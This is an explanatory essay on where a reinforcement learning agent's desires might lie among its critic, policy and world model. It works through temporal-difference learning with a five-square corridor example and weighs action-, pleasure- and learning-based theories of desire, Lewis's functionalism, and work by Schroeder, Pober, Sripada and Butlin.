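# Whether a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Desires Lie in One Component or Are Spread Across Critic, Policy and World Model

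## What are the parts of a reinforcement learning agent, and what does a desire do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for the results. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games, control robots and answer questions in conversation. The program is called the agent, and whatever it observes and acts on is its environment. In many agents, one part chooses actions and another estimates future reward. Some also have a part that predicts the results of an action.

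Engineers and philosophers both talk about what reinforcement learning agents want. Whether such talk is ever literally true is disputed, but if some agents do have desires, we can ask whether those desires lie in one part of the agent or in several together. The answer has some practical importance because the parts learn by different rules and may respond differently in conditions unlike those in training. It also depends on what a desire is, which philosophers disagree about. The parts are easier to describe than desire, so they come first.

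### The loop and the parts

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, or as much of it as its inputs reveal, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. Some tasks continue indefinitely, while others are divided into episodes, such as single games of chess.

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, which may mean passing up a small reward now for a larger one later. Most methods count a delayed reward for less than an immediate one, multiplying it by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 on the next step, 0.9 on the step after that, then 0.81, and so on. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards from some moment onward. By convention the reward comes from outside the agent, and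 the parts that matter here are the learned ones inside it.

The policy, or actor, maps the agent's observations to probabilities of actions. It may be a table with a row for each state in a simple agent, but it is usually a neural network in modern ones. Given an observation, a policy can produce an action even if nothing else in the agent is running.

The critic, or value function, estimates how much reward will follow from a state s if the agent keeps behaving as it does now. This estimate is written V(s). Value in this sense differs from reward, and Julia Haas illustrates the difference with a cup of coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high expected value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. Value also depends on the agent's current behaviour.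 If someone always gets distracted after grinding the beans and rarely makes the coffee, an accurate critic would give grinding a low value.

The world model predicts which state, and sometimes which reward, will follow an action. An agent can use these predictions to compare actions before taking any of them.

Not every agent has all of these parts. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) sorts methods without a world model into policy-based, value-based and actor–critic methods. A purely policy-based agent has no critic. A purely value-based agent scores the available actions and takes the best, so it has no separately learned policy. An actor–critic agent learns both. Model-based agents also have a world model. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), they use experience mainly to learn this model, and either derive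 a policy from it afterwards or learn the two at the same time. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which Bista (2026) covers among the planning methods in *Reinforcement Learning*, has a policy, a critic and a world model.

The actor–critic design deserves the most attention here because it is where the question of a desire's location first arises. An actor–critic agent has at least two components where a desire could lie, whereas an agent with only a policy has one. Actor–critic algorithms are also common, and include PPO, one of the standard algorithms of recent years.

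### The temporal-difference error

A critic has to learn its estimates from experience. It could wait until the episode ends, add up the rewards, and compare the total with its estimate. Temporal-difference learning instead corrects each estimate using the estimate made one step later. Haas explains this with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 percent, and on Tuesday, with another day's information, at 60 percent. The forecaster can already conclude that Monday's figure was probably too high, and can lower the figure for similar Mondays without waiting for Saturday.

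Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives the reward r on the way. The temporal-difference error, written δ (delta), is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The last term is the critic's old estimate. The terms before it form the new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state the agent has reached. δ is positive when the step went better than the critic estimated and negative when it went worse. The final state of an episode has a value of zero because no reward follows it.

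The critic uses δ to correct itself:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each new experience shifts the estimate. The target of the correction includes another estimate, V(s′), which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping makes learning fast, but it can also spread an error in one state's value to the values of the states that lead to it.

The actor uses the same δ differently. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers and π(a|s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s. Then, in the simplest version,

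θ ← θ + βδ ∇log π(a|s)

where β is the actor's own learning rate and the last factor is the direction in which to change θ so as to make the action just taken more probable. If δ is positive, the action becomes more likely in that state. If δ is negative, it becomes less likely. In the critic, then, the error corrects a prediction, while in the actor it strengthens or weakens a tendency to act. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) accordingly describes the error as the feedback that passes from critic to actor. The arrangement is an old one: Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson published an actor–critic algorithm, in the form of an artificial neural network, in 1983.

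In this scheme, the actor learns about good and bad outcomes only through δ, which depends in part on what the critic has already learned.

### A corridor with a coin

A small example shows how this works. A corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in square 1 and can move left or right (a move left from square 1 leaves it where it is). Square 5 contains a coin. Entering that square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and no other move gives a reward. The discount factor is 0.9 and both learning rates are 0.5. At the start, every value is 0 and the policy gives each move a probability of 0.5 in every square.

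Until the agent finds the coin, every reward and every value is 0, so every error is 0 and neither part learns. When the agent first steps from square 4 to square 5, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and V(4) rises from 0 to 0.5. The policy changes as well. If it stores a score for each move and turns the difference between the scores into a probability with the usual softmax function, the probability of moving right from square 4 rises from 0.5 to about 0.62.

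Suppose that in the next episode the agent happens to walk straight to the coin. Its steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 still give no error. The step from 3 to 4 earns no reward, but V(4) is now 0.5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. This error raises V(3) to 0.225 and the probability of moving right from square 3 from 0.5 to about 0.56. The critic's estimate for square 4 has therefore shifted the policy towards going there, as a reward would have.

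If the agent keeps walking straight to the coin, the values spread backward along the corridor one square per episode:

| Episodes completed | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Many | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The last row gives the correct values for a policy that always moves right. Square 4 is one move from the coin and has a value of 1. Squares 3, 2 and 1 have values of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Once the critic has these values, the error on every rightward step is zero. For example, moving from square 3 to square 4 gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. The agent still collects the coin in every episode, but it learns nothing more from doing so.

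Errors return if something unexpected happens. If the trained agent steps left from square 3 to square 2, the error is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or −0.171, and the leftward move becomes a little less likely. If someone takes the coin away, the error is −1 when the agent arrives in square 5.

Two features of these values matter when reading the agent's desires off the critic. First, the values depend on the policy. If the agent moves left or right at random, the correct values of the first four squares are roughly 0.27, 0.34, 0.47 and 0.71, even though the coin, the corridor and the reward are the same as before. Second, the square with the coin in it has a value of 0, the lowest in the corridor, because the reward is counted on entering the square and nothing comes after. The states with the highest values are therefore promising positions, which are not quite the same as the things the agent wants.

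A world model for the corridor would record where each move leads and what reward it brings. For example, it would record that moving right from square 3 leads to square 4, and that moving right from square 4 leads to square 5 and a reward of 1. With this model and the critic's final values, the agent could choose a move in square 3 without using a policy. Moving right is worth 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, and moving left is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73.

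### What desires do

We can start to describe desire by listing its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, or feel an urge to if she cannot do so at once. She finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant. Her mind keeps coming back to tea, and having some seems to her a good idea.

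The most familiar of these effects is action. A desire tends to move its owner to act, though often no action follows. Someone who craves a mango and has none in the house may be unwilling to go out to the shop, but still wants the mango. Which action a desire leads to also depends on belief. The same desire will send a person to the fridge, to the shop or to a friend, according to where that person thinks the mangoes are. *Desire* (Pettit, 1998) describes an account that characterizes desire by the job it does with belief in producing action, without mentioning any particular feeling. This report calls that job the motivational role.

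Desires also have a hedonic role. According to Schroeder's *Desire* (2006), they incline us to joy when they are satisfied and to sorrow when they are frustrated. This role extends to outcomes the person can't control. For example, someone who wants a committee to decide in their favor will be glad or sorry at the result even if they could do nothing to influence it.

A desire also directs attention. When Nora visits her boyfriend, she will notice a new tin of tea on the kitchen counter. A football supporter picks the score out of a conversation across the room. The corridor agent has no counterpart to this because it observes a single number and has nothing to select from, but agents that take in images or long texts may well have one.

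Desires also help determine what learning reinforces, though this learning role is less obvious than the others. If Nora wants tea and finds that a certain café serves it, getting the tea strengthens her habit of going there. If she had wanted quiet, the same visit might have taught her to stay away. The learning role came into philosophy largely through the study of the brain's reward system, and it seems the closest of the roles to reinforcement learning. Some philosophers hold that one of these roles is the essence of desire and that the others are merely its usual effects.

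Which of a desire's jobs matters most affects how we measure the desire's strength, though the question can seem idle in ordinary human life because the jobs go together so regularly. Philosophers usually measure a desire's strength by its power over action, but according to the encyclopedia's article, every theory of desire has its own measure, such as how much pleasure satisfying the desire would bring or how much learning it would cause. In the corridor, these measures soon diverge. After a single success, the policy gives a probability of 0.62 to the move that obtains the coin, while the critic's estimate for the same square is 0.5, and no rule links the two figures. By the end of training, the agent heads for the coin every time, but getting it produces an error of zero and therefore no learning. Measured by learning, the agent's desire for the coin would have faded away as its pursuit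 of the coin became perfect. A defender of this measure could fairly reply that the coin would still drive learning if it turned up somewhere unexpected. That may be so, but the measure would then concern what would happen in other circumstances rather than what the agent's present success is doing.

Wanting a thing for itself also differs from wanting it as a means to something else. Nora, for example, wants the kettle to boil only because she wants tea. We can't tell which kind of wanting is involved from the critic's numbers alone, since square 4's value of 1 comes entirely from the coin next door but looks like any other value. The same is true of the value Haas's coffee drinker places on the beans.

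### Roles and the states that fill them

The talk of jobs and roles comes from functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists hold that the kind of mental state something is depends on its role in the system it belongs to, not on what it is made of. That role is a pattern of causes and effects, including how the senses affect the state, how the state affects behavior, and how it interacts with other mental states.

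The standard example is pain, which is, very roughly, the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce distress, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for it to stop, and wincing or moaning. Suppose that a certain kind of nerve activity does all this in humans. That activity then fills the role of pain in humans, and philosophers call it the realizer of pain. A quite different physical state might fill the role in a creature built differently, and a functionalist would say that creature was in pain too. By the same reasoning, a critic made of numbers in a computer's memory could realize a mental state just as a piece of brain could, as long as it had the right causes and effects.

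A club's treasurer illustrates the difference between a role and its realizer. The role consists of collecting subscriptions, paying bills and keeping accounts. The realizer is whoever performs these duties, Mrs. Jones this year and Mr. Patel the next. Functionalists disagree about which of the two a mental term refers to. Some identify pain with the role, meaning the property of being in some state or other that does pain's job. Others identify it with the realizer, so that pain in humans is the nerve activity itself. If a desire is a realizer, asking where it lies in an agent means asking for a particular piece of machinery. If it is a role, it is a more abstract property of the agent, though one can still ask which pieces of machinery give the agent that property.

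The treasurer example also shows that the same facts about who does what can be described in different ways. In some clubs, one member collects the subscriptions, another pays the bills, and a third keeps the books. We could say that the club has three officers and no treasurer, that the three fill the post together, or that the one who holds the money is the treasurer and the others are assistants.

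Functionalism alone does not determine which of these answers is right. The philosopher David Lewis proposed defining mental states by collecting everything commonly held about them, replacing each mental term with a variable, and asserting that there are states related to one another, to the senses and to behavior in the ways described. Functionalists who follow this method usually require that, in any one individual, a single set of states fits the description. This requirement does not settle whether the state that fits the description of a desire must sit inside one component or may be a combination that spans several. The distinction in philosophy of mind between core and total realizers bears on this question.

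Functionalists about desire generally require a state to do only enough of the things on the list, and they tend to leave "enough" vague. Interpretationism, a neighboring view, holds that a desire belongs to the whole creature and is not an inner state. The creature has the desire because its pattern of behavior makes sense when an observer credits it with wanting something. An interpretationist would think it a mistake to look for the desire among the parts, though the parts would still explain how the behavior comes about.

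In the corridor, the policy moves the agent to the right. The critic supplies the estimates that determine whether an outcome counts as better or worse than expected, and so determines much of what the agent's learning reinforces. If there is a world model, it contains the information that the coin is at the far end. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay from an online forum, suggests thinking of a model-based learner as an agent with desires, accompanied by a little demon that keeps altering them. This separates the desires from the process that revises them. Someone who thought the learning role essential would draw the line elsewhere, since on that view a desire is something that drives learning. We may assume that a single state moves, pleases and teaches a human being, but when an agent's designers have given these jobs to different parts, it is unclear which part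 has the desire, or whether the parts have it only together.

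## Why might a desire have to be a single thing in the agent?

If only one of a desire's jobs were essential, the desire would lie in whichever part of the agent did that job, and the other parts would matter only as its causes or effects. Philosophers have proposed single-feature theories of this kind based on action, on pleasure and on learning. Others keep all the jobs but argue that one state must lie behind them, either as their common cause or as whatever the word "desire" names.

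### Theories with one essential job

The most widely held theory of desire makes action essential. In its simplest form, the theory is that desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This is too broad, because people who stutter are disposed to stutter but usually have no desire to. *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987) adds belief to the definition, so that people who desire something are disposed to take whatever actions they believe are likely to bring it about.

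Under the theory, an actor–critic agent's desires would lie in the policy, but the fit is imperfect. The trained corridor agent is disposed to move right, which gets it the coin. If someone put the coin in square 1 and started the agent in square 3, it would still move right at first. It is disposed to make a certain movement, and nothing in the policy corresponds to a belief about where that movement leads. On Smith's definition, the policy may count as having a desire only in combination with another part of the agent.

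Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, which Smithies discusses in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, raises a related doubt. Radioman turns on every radio he finds switched off. He isn't after music or news, and he gets no pleasure from it. Quinn and many others conclude that he has no reason to turn on radios, and Smithies adds that he has no desire to. A policy by itself looks rather like Radioman. In a reply that Lauria and Deonna report in *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker suggest that Radioman lacks a wider set of dispositions, such as a disposition to form long-term plans. If he also thought highly of switched-on radios, he would only be more puzzling. This reply still ties desire to action, but it requires more than the corridor agent's policy contains.

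Some desires also seem to be for things that action can't bring about, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of wanting pi to be a rational number. A defender of the action-based theory can call this a wish rather than a desire, or can insist that the disposition to act exists even though sensible people never act on it. Tan disputes the first reply in *Can machines have desires?*, a 2019 Brown University undergraduate thesis, arguing that the line between wishes and desires is not deep. Someone who wishes for a thing and then discovers a way to get it has changed a belief, but not their attitude to the thing.

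Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are a more extreme case. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground and unable to act, who care a great deal about the local weather. If they can want sunshine, a disposition to act isn't essential to desire. Strawson was sympathetic to a pleasure-based theory of desire. In Smithies's refined version, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to feel pleased when one believes that it is so, or displeased when one believes that it isn't.

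Smithies thinks this still isn't quite right, because someone can desire something without being disposed to feel pleased when they believe it will come true. Charlotte wants to watch a certain sport again, but the idea appeals to her only while she is unsure whether she will get the chance. Once she believes she will, or that she won't, she loses interest. Smithies therefore replaces belief with imagination, so that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it when one imagines it.

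Reinforcement learning agents probably don't feel anything, and if they don't, pleasure-based theories imply that they have no desires. We can still ask which part of the agent comes closest in function. For Strawson's version, it may be the temporal-difference error, since a positive error is something like a pleasant surprise. For Smithies's version, it is more plausibly the critic, which can evaluate a state the agent is not in if given a description of it. An old objection to pleasure-based theories is that pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants and so can't be the wanting itself. The same objection applies to the temporal-difference error, which is also an effect, since the agent calculates it from the reward and the critic's estimates.

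Learning-based theories of desire are the newest and the least intuitive. Fred Dretske argued in 1988 that desires determine which outcomes drive reward-based learning. Timothy Schroeder turned this into a definition in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Nomy Arpaly developed it a decade later in *In Praise of Desire*. On their account, to desire P intrinsically, or for its own sake, is "to constitute P as a reward". They use "reward" as a technical term for whatever triggers reward-based learning.

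On this learning-based theory, an actor–critic agent's desires lie in the machinery that produces the learning signal, not in the policy. Suppose an engineer finishes training the corridor agent, deletes the critic and keeps the policy. The agent behaves as before and goes straight to the coin. But it no longer learns, so the theory has the odd consequence that it no longer wants the coin.

Critics have pointed to a similar oddity in the theory as applied to living things. It implies that a creature that learned in the right way could desire sunny days even if it couldn't move and felt neither gladness when the sun came out nor gloom when it rained. Most people would find that hard to accept. Defenders reply that we shouldn't expect to learn what desire is by consulting our concept of it. Water is H₂O, even though people learn the word "water" without studying chemistry. The strength of this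 reply depends on the evidence that desire is like water in this respect, which comes from research on the brain.

### The common-cause argument

Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. Groups of cells in the midbrain release it to many other regions, and Schroeder and others call these cells, with some of their connections, the reward system. The argument that desire lies there runs as follows:

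1. "Desire" refers to a natural kind. Like "water", it picks out whatever underlying thing explains the familiar signs.
2. The reward system is a common cause of the action, pleasure and attention that we associate with desire.
3. Nothing else in the brain is a cause of all of them.
4. Desire is therefore the reward system's activity or some state of that system.

Carolyn Morillo argued along these lines in *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990), as Schroeder did later, but they drew different conclusions. Morillo identified the release of dopamine with pleasure. Because this release, together with belief, also causes action, she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder took the release to be a learning signal and pleasure to be one of its effects, partly because rats that have lost their dopamine system still seem to enjoy sweet tastes. The same argument therefore supports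 a pleasure-based theory or a learning-based one, depending on what dopamine does.

Some of the best evidence for the second premise comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells. As Tan notes, the most severe cases end in complete paralysis, and patients can't get moving again by thinking about what would be best or right. This suggests that voluntary action needs the reward system.

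Even if every desire has to act through the dopamine system, it doesn't follow that all desires lie there, as a review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. The reviewer suggests that desires based on judgments about what would be best might come from outside the system and then use it to produce action. This seems to me the most serious objection to locating desires in the reward system, because one can accept almost all of the evidence for that view and still reject it.

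The second premise may also be too simple. It describes a one-way chain from dopamine to pleasure and action, but the reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* thinks pleasure and action may affect each other in loops in the brain. The reviewer also notes that about 14 percent of midbrain dopamine neurons respond to unpleasant events such as pain.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that desire has a single nature, not that it has a single location. In Schroeder's account, standing desires are representations in the cortex and hypothalamus that can send signals to dopamine cells. Nora's desire for tea would consist of a representation of tea together with its connection to the reward system.

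### Is there a common cause in an artificial agent?

The temporal-difference error is the obvious candidate for this single thing in an actor–critic agent. It drives learning in both the critic and the policy, much as dopamine is supposed to affect many parts of the brain, but it doesn't cause the agent's present actions. The trained corridor agent walks to the coin with an error of zero at every step. Removing the error, or the critic that helps produce it, would leave the agent walking as before, whereas a person who loses enough dopamine cells can't walk.

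The error did cause the actions, because it shaped the policy during training, but that doesn't mean the desire lies in the error. A driving instructor also shapes a pupil's habits, and we don't say that the pupil's later wish to turn left belongs to the instructor.

The argument works better for a purely value-based agent, which uses the same estimates to choose its actions and to calculate its errors, so one component affects both action and learning. Whether an artificial agent has the required kind of common cause therefore depends on its design.

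This matters for Tan's thesis, which applies the reward theory to a program that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart forwards or backwards. In Tan's description, the critic estimates the reward for each push, and the actor favors the push with the higher estimate. The program then corrects its estimate for the push it made, V, using the difference between the reward it gets, r, and that estimate (r − V). Drawing on a theory of Nicholas Shea's, Tan argues that these numbers have real content because the program keeps the pole up in varied conditions, feedback has shaped it to do so, and it succeeds by using internal quantities that correlate with the relevant facts. Since r contributes to a learning signal that makes rewarded pushes more likely, Tan concludes that the program treats r as a reward and can plausibly have desires.

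In standard actor–critic methods, by contrast, the critic affects the actor only through the error, and its estimates aren't a basis for choice. Suppose someone changes the trained critic's estimate for square 4 of the corridor from 1 to 0. The policy still moves right in square 3, but the error on that step is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so moving right becomes less likely in future. In an agent of the kind Tan describes, lowering the estimate for moving right to 0 would change the choice at once.

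Part of Tan's argument still holds after the correction. In a standard agent, r still contributes to a learning signal, and a positive signal still strengthens the action that led to it, as the reward theory requires. Tan's case for the content of the critic's estimates needs repair because it rests on how the actor uses them to choose, but it could appeal instead to their use in calculating the error. The suggestion that a single set of estimates both guides action and is updated from the results doesn't hold for a standard agent. Tan's program is closer to a value-based agent, and it makes the critic look more like the seat of desire than it is in the standard design.

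Tan's formula also leaves out the value of the next state. With that term, a step can produce a positive error without any reward, as the step from square 3 to square 4 did early in training. If anything that produces a learning signal is a reward, the agent seems to want square 4 for its own sake. Schroeder can answer that an intrinsic desire must be able to keep producing the signal without depending on an association with something else. Square 4 can't, because its value would fade if the coin disappeared. But this answer ties intrinsic desire to the reward itself rather than to the critic's estimates, and in most artificial agents the reward comes from outside the agent.

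### Reward received and reward expected

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the reward system. The system tracks both the reward the organism is receiving now and the reward it can expect next. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with states on the side that tracks current reward. Pober holds that to desire something is to expect, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding. This expectation is not an ordinary belief.

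Two examples motivate the change. Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer buys a candy bar he loved as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want the candy bar. Pober finds it more natural to say that Marge acquired a desire and that Homer had a desire that ended in disappointment. The corridor agent is like Marge before it first finds the coin, and like Homer if someone removes the coin after training.

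Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Marge had always wanted something that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober accepts this as a possible answer but puts more weight on timing. A desire leads us to try to get something, so it has to be active before we get it. A response to received reward comes too late to do this, but an expectation can come early enough.

Pober's theory seems to favor the critic when applied to an artificial agent, but the timing argument supports this only if the agent chooses actions by consulting value estimates. According to that argument, the expectation is the desire because it causes action. In a standard actor–critic agent, the critic's current estimate plays no part in choosing the action, so the same reasoning would favor the policy instead.

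Arpaly and Schroeder rejected identifying desires with expected reward because, they argue, predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, and differ in what we should do with them. We should give up the belief if the day turns out gray, but if we had a machine that controlled the weather, we should use it to satisfy the desire.

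This reply works well for people but less well for the critic. When reward falls short of the critic's estimate, the agent lowers the estimate, as one should with a belief. Someone who locates the agent's desires in the critic could respond that the estimates also help train a policy to seek out highly valued states, and so function more like a desire, though the policy still does the seeking.

### Whatever fills the role

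The third argument for a single realizer comes from Lewis (1972). In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, he takes a mental term to name the state that fills a role (its realizer), not the role itself. Once science finds which physical state fills the role of desire, it follows from the definition that desire is that state, and nobody has to decide to identify the two. This argument doesn't require desire to have one essential job or one common cause.

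Lewis explains the idea with a detective who says that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder and describes what each did. We learn what the names mean from the story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, then they are X, Y and Z. If it is true of nobody, the names refer to nobody. If it is true of two different sets of people, Lewis is inclined to say that the names again refer to nobody, because they were supposed to pick out the only people who fit. Similarly, "the moon of Mars" fails to refer because Mars has two moons, and "the moon of Venus" because Venus has none.

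Small mistakes don't matter much. If the detective has one of the times wrong but the rest of the story fits Plum, Peacock and Mustard, they are still the culprits. The names go to whoever fits best, if the fit is close enough and nobody else fits equally well.

In an actor–critic agent, no component fits the whole description of desire. The policy fits what we commonly say about desire and action, while the critic fits more of what we say about learning and, if we allow the analogy, about pleasure and disappointment. If the policy fits better than the critic, and fits closely enough, the agent's desires are states of the policy. If neither fits closely enough, the agent has no desires. If the two fit equally well, "desire" again refers to nothing in the agent, even though each component does much of what desires do.

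Which of these cases applies depends on how much each part of the description counts, and Lewis gives no formula for that. He calls the notion of a near fit "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". Someone who thinks desires mainly move us to act will choose the policy, while someone drawn to the reward theory will choose the critic.

The comparison also leaves out a joint state of the policy and critic. Lewis's definition doesn't confine the realizer to one component, so this joint state might fit the description better than a state of either component alone. On Lewis's account, the agent would then have a single state of desire spread over two components.

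## Which jobs of desire do the critic and the policy each perform?

On Lewis's account, an agent's desires are whichever states best fit the description of desire, so it helps to know which of desire's jobs each component does. One way to find out is to remove a component and see which jobs are no longer done. The result may depend on when the component is removed, because it may be essential during training and idle afterward. Removal also shows only that a component contributes to a job, not that it performs the job itself.

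### Moving the agent to act

In a trained actor–critic agent, the policy alone chooses the actions, which is why the corridor agent could lose its critic and still walk to the coin. Engineers often deploy such agents without a critic. If we delete the policy and keep the critic, the agent can't act, because the critic's values rank the squares but don't record which move leads to which square. A world model could supply that information.

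Other designs, known as value-based agents, rely on the same estimates to guide choice and drive learning. One example is a deep Q-network, or DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate, for each action available in a state, the return to expect from taking that action now and the best actions afterward. To learn, the agent compares its old estimate for the action it took with the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state.

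AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has one network that proposes moves and another, the value network, that estimates how good a board position is. The program uses both to search ahead. In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin points out that the value network evaluates possible future positions, and that these evaluations affect how likely the program is to make moves expected to lead to those positions. This happens during play, when the program receives no reward and learns nothing.

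| Agent | What selects the action | Use of value estimates in selecting it | Effect of deleting them after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor–critic | The policy | None | Behavior stays the same |
| Deep Q-network | The action values | The highest estimate wins | The agent can't choose |
| AlphaGo | A search using both networks | They help decide between moves | The program plays differently |

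The first row poses a difficulty for valuationism, a theory of human agency that the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada set out in a 2025 article. According to *Human Agent Architecture Has a Valuationist Structure*, a University of Oslo talk abstract, people always act on the basis of value representations. Roughly, these represent how good or bad a person's options are, as quantities rather than as thoughts made up of concepts. An agent with a trained policy seems able to act without them.

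Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv have used policies of this kind to argue that choice doesn't always depend on value. An agent that learns the best policy for rock, paper, scissors will play each move with a probability of one third. This probability is different from the move's value, which would be zero against an opponent who also chose evenly, if a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1.

*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) offers two replies. The first is that the best policy maximizes expected value, so it carries information about which actions do that. This seems weak, since we can draw that conclusion only if we already know that the policy is the best one. The second, more persuasive reply is that the agent can use value when it learns rather than when it chooses. The rewards that follow an action determine whether learning makes that action more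 or less likely, and by how much. Rewards therefore place very different outcomes on one scale, even if the agent never consults that scale when it acts.

In an actor–critic agent, the critic's estimates help provide this scale. Sripada's second reply thus gives value a part in explaining what a trained policy does, but only through the policy's training. It doesn't show that the agent uses a value when it acts, as the motivational role would require of the critic.

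### Being pleased or displeased

We don't know whether any program feels pleasure, but we can ask whether a component has a state that does what pleasure does. Butlin looks for the conditions under which a state would be a valenced experience, one that feels good or bad. The state must pick out something present or imagined, such as an action, a situation or an object. It must also motivate an action for or against that thing. The pain of touching a bruise makes us stop touching it, delight in a view makes us seek it out, and fear of a rearing cobra makes us back away. The state may affect action immediately or through learning.

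Butlin contrasts these cases with a habit. Suppose past conditioning makes someone turn left at a certain junction. Reaching the junction causes the turn, but turning left is not a way of being for or against the junction. The corridor agent's policy is much like this. Being in square 3 causes the agent to move right, but nothing in the policy evaluates square 3.

A more tentative condition is that a valenced state should be an input to further cognition rather than a direct cause of action. Butlin counts AlphaGo's value estimates as candidates for valenced states because they evaluate imagined positions and the search then uses those evaluations. A DQN also estimates how well things will go, but its outputs come at the end of the process of evaluating actions. Butlin therefore thinks they are more like feelings of motivation, which on this view are not valenced experiences.

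None of this would make AlphaGo sentient. Butlin treats consciousness as a further condition, so a state could meet all the other conditions without being conscious.

An ordinary critic has a mixed result under the same conditions. During training, it evaluates the agent's current state, and its estimates make the agent more likely to seek out some states and avoid others through the temporal-difference error. The critic therefore seems to motivate the agent by way of learning. After training, it may still produce the same estimates, but they don't motivate the agent if nothing uses them.

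The case for the critic during training is also open to doubt. Butlin considers a network that processes an input, produces an action and then "receives" a reward, meaning that the reward determines how its weights change. The reward comes too late to affect how the network processed that input. If a valenced experience must arise during processing, the network has none that evaluates the input. A critic avoids part of this difficulty because it produces its estimate while processing the input. But the estimate affects the policy only through later changes to the weights, and it is unclear whether that makes it an input to further cognition.

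Some systems do process reward. Butlin gives the example of algorithm distillation, in which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can connect rewards with earlier observations and actions and change its behavior as a result. Butlin therefore allows that reward could cause valenced experiences.

Desires are supposed to incline their owners to joy when satisfied. But when the trained agent gets the coin in the corridor, the error is zero, and so is the value of the square it has just entered. The critic's estimate is highest one step earlier. If the critic has anything like a hedonic state, it is more like looking forward to the coin than enjoying it.

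In his post *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that pleasure represents adaptive value and can be unconscious. He counts as unconscious pleasures the signals about sugar and fat that travel from the gut to structures beneath the brain's cortex. On this view, a lack of consciousness wouldn't by itself stop a critic from filling the hedonic role. But it isn't obvious what adaptive value would mean for a program that didn't evolve and has no life to maintain.

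Butlin discusses a related objection, that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests that valenced experience requires. The reply is that animals have valenced experiences in connection with external events, including reproduction, and that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind them. Since conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system, it shouldn't matter that the system has no life to maintain. This reply counters the claim that machines are ruled out in principle, but it leaves open whether a critic replicates the right processes.

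### Fixing what learning reinforces

The critic matters most to the learning role, as we can see by deleting the corridor agent's critic at the start of training and leaving the learning rule otherwise unchanged. Both value terms disappear from the error, leaving only the reward. The step from square 4 to square 5 still produces an error of 1, so the agent learns to move right from square 4. No other step brings a reward, so the agent keeps moving at random in squares 1 to 3, however long it trains. An agent that moves at random everywhere needs 20 moves on average to reach the coin. One that has learned only the last step needs about 13, and one trained with a critic needs 4.

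The agent could still learn without a critic if we changed its learning rule. Policy gradient methods, which Sripada describes, can do this by waiting until the episode ends and then strengthening each action according to the rewards that followed it. This would eventually teach the agent to walk to the coin. But it would also strengthen any leftward steps the agent took along the way, because the coin came after those too. The rightward steps would become stronger than the leftward ones only over many episodes, because they tend to bring the coin sooner.

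Animals make similar mistakes. Tan recounts a 1948 experiment in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave caged pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they did. One pigeon began circling its cage and another began thrusting its head into a corner, apparently because they happened to be doing this just before food arrived. A critic that had learned the feeding schedule would have predicted the food, so its arrival would have produced no error to reinforce the circling.

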